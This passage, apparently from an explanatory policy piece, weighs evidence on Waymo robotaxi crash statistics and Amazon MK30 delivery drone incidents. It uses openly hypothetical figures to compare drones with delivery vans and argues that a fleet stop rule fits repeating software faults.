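Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the NTSB when it proposed the 2021 change, thinks self-driving cars "need to be held to a higher standard", according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) quotes Todd Spencer, president of a US association of independent truck drivers, as saying the industry fights "even minimal transparency and accountability". It also reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded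 in California by 19 November 2026.

That count is weak evidence against Waymo, because the company also operates most of the state's driverless taxis. The *Los Angeles Times* found that accidents involving Waymo vehicles in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but that its crash rate per million miles was falling. Robotaxi companies also have to report scrapes to a federal agency, which human drivers would never do, so comparing raw crash counts with those for human drivers makes robotaxis look worse than they are.

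Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. These figures are an important argument against rules that would keep robotaxis off the road altogether, because people would then take more trips with human drivers. The figures do not measure how often the cars hit gates or disrupt roadworks.

Amazon has less evidence for its claim that incidents are extremely rare. Delivery vans also hit poles, gates and low cables. Suppose a van delivers 150 parcels a day and its driver hits a fixed object once every 500 working days. These invented figures give one strike per 75,000 deliveries, which is within the range of one per 40,000 to 200,000 estimated for the MK30. Drones could therefore plausibly be better or worse than vans. To settle the question, Amazon would have to publish how many flights it makes and every contact with a structure,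 and delivery companies would have to publish the same data for their vans.

The strongest argument for stricter rules is that software faults repeat. Two drones with the same software and the same obstacle record hit the crane in Tolleson, whereas if one van driver misses a crane, the next will probably see it. Requiring a fleet stop rule would address this directly and cause little disruption when nothing is wrong. Limiting the number of flights would also reduce damage, but by moving more parcels to vans.
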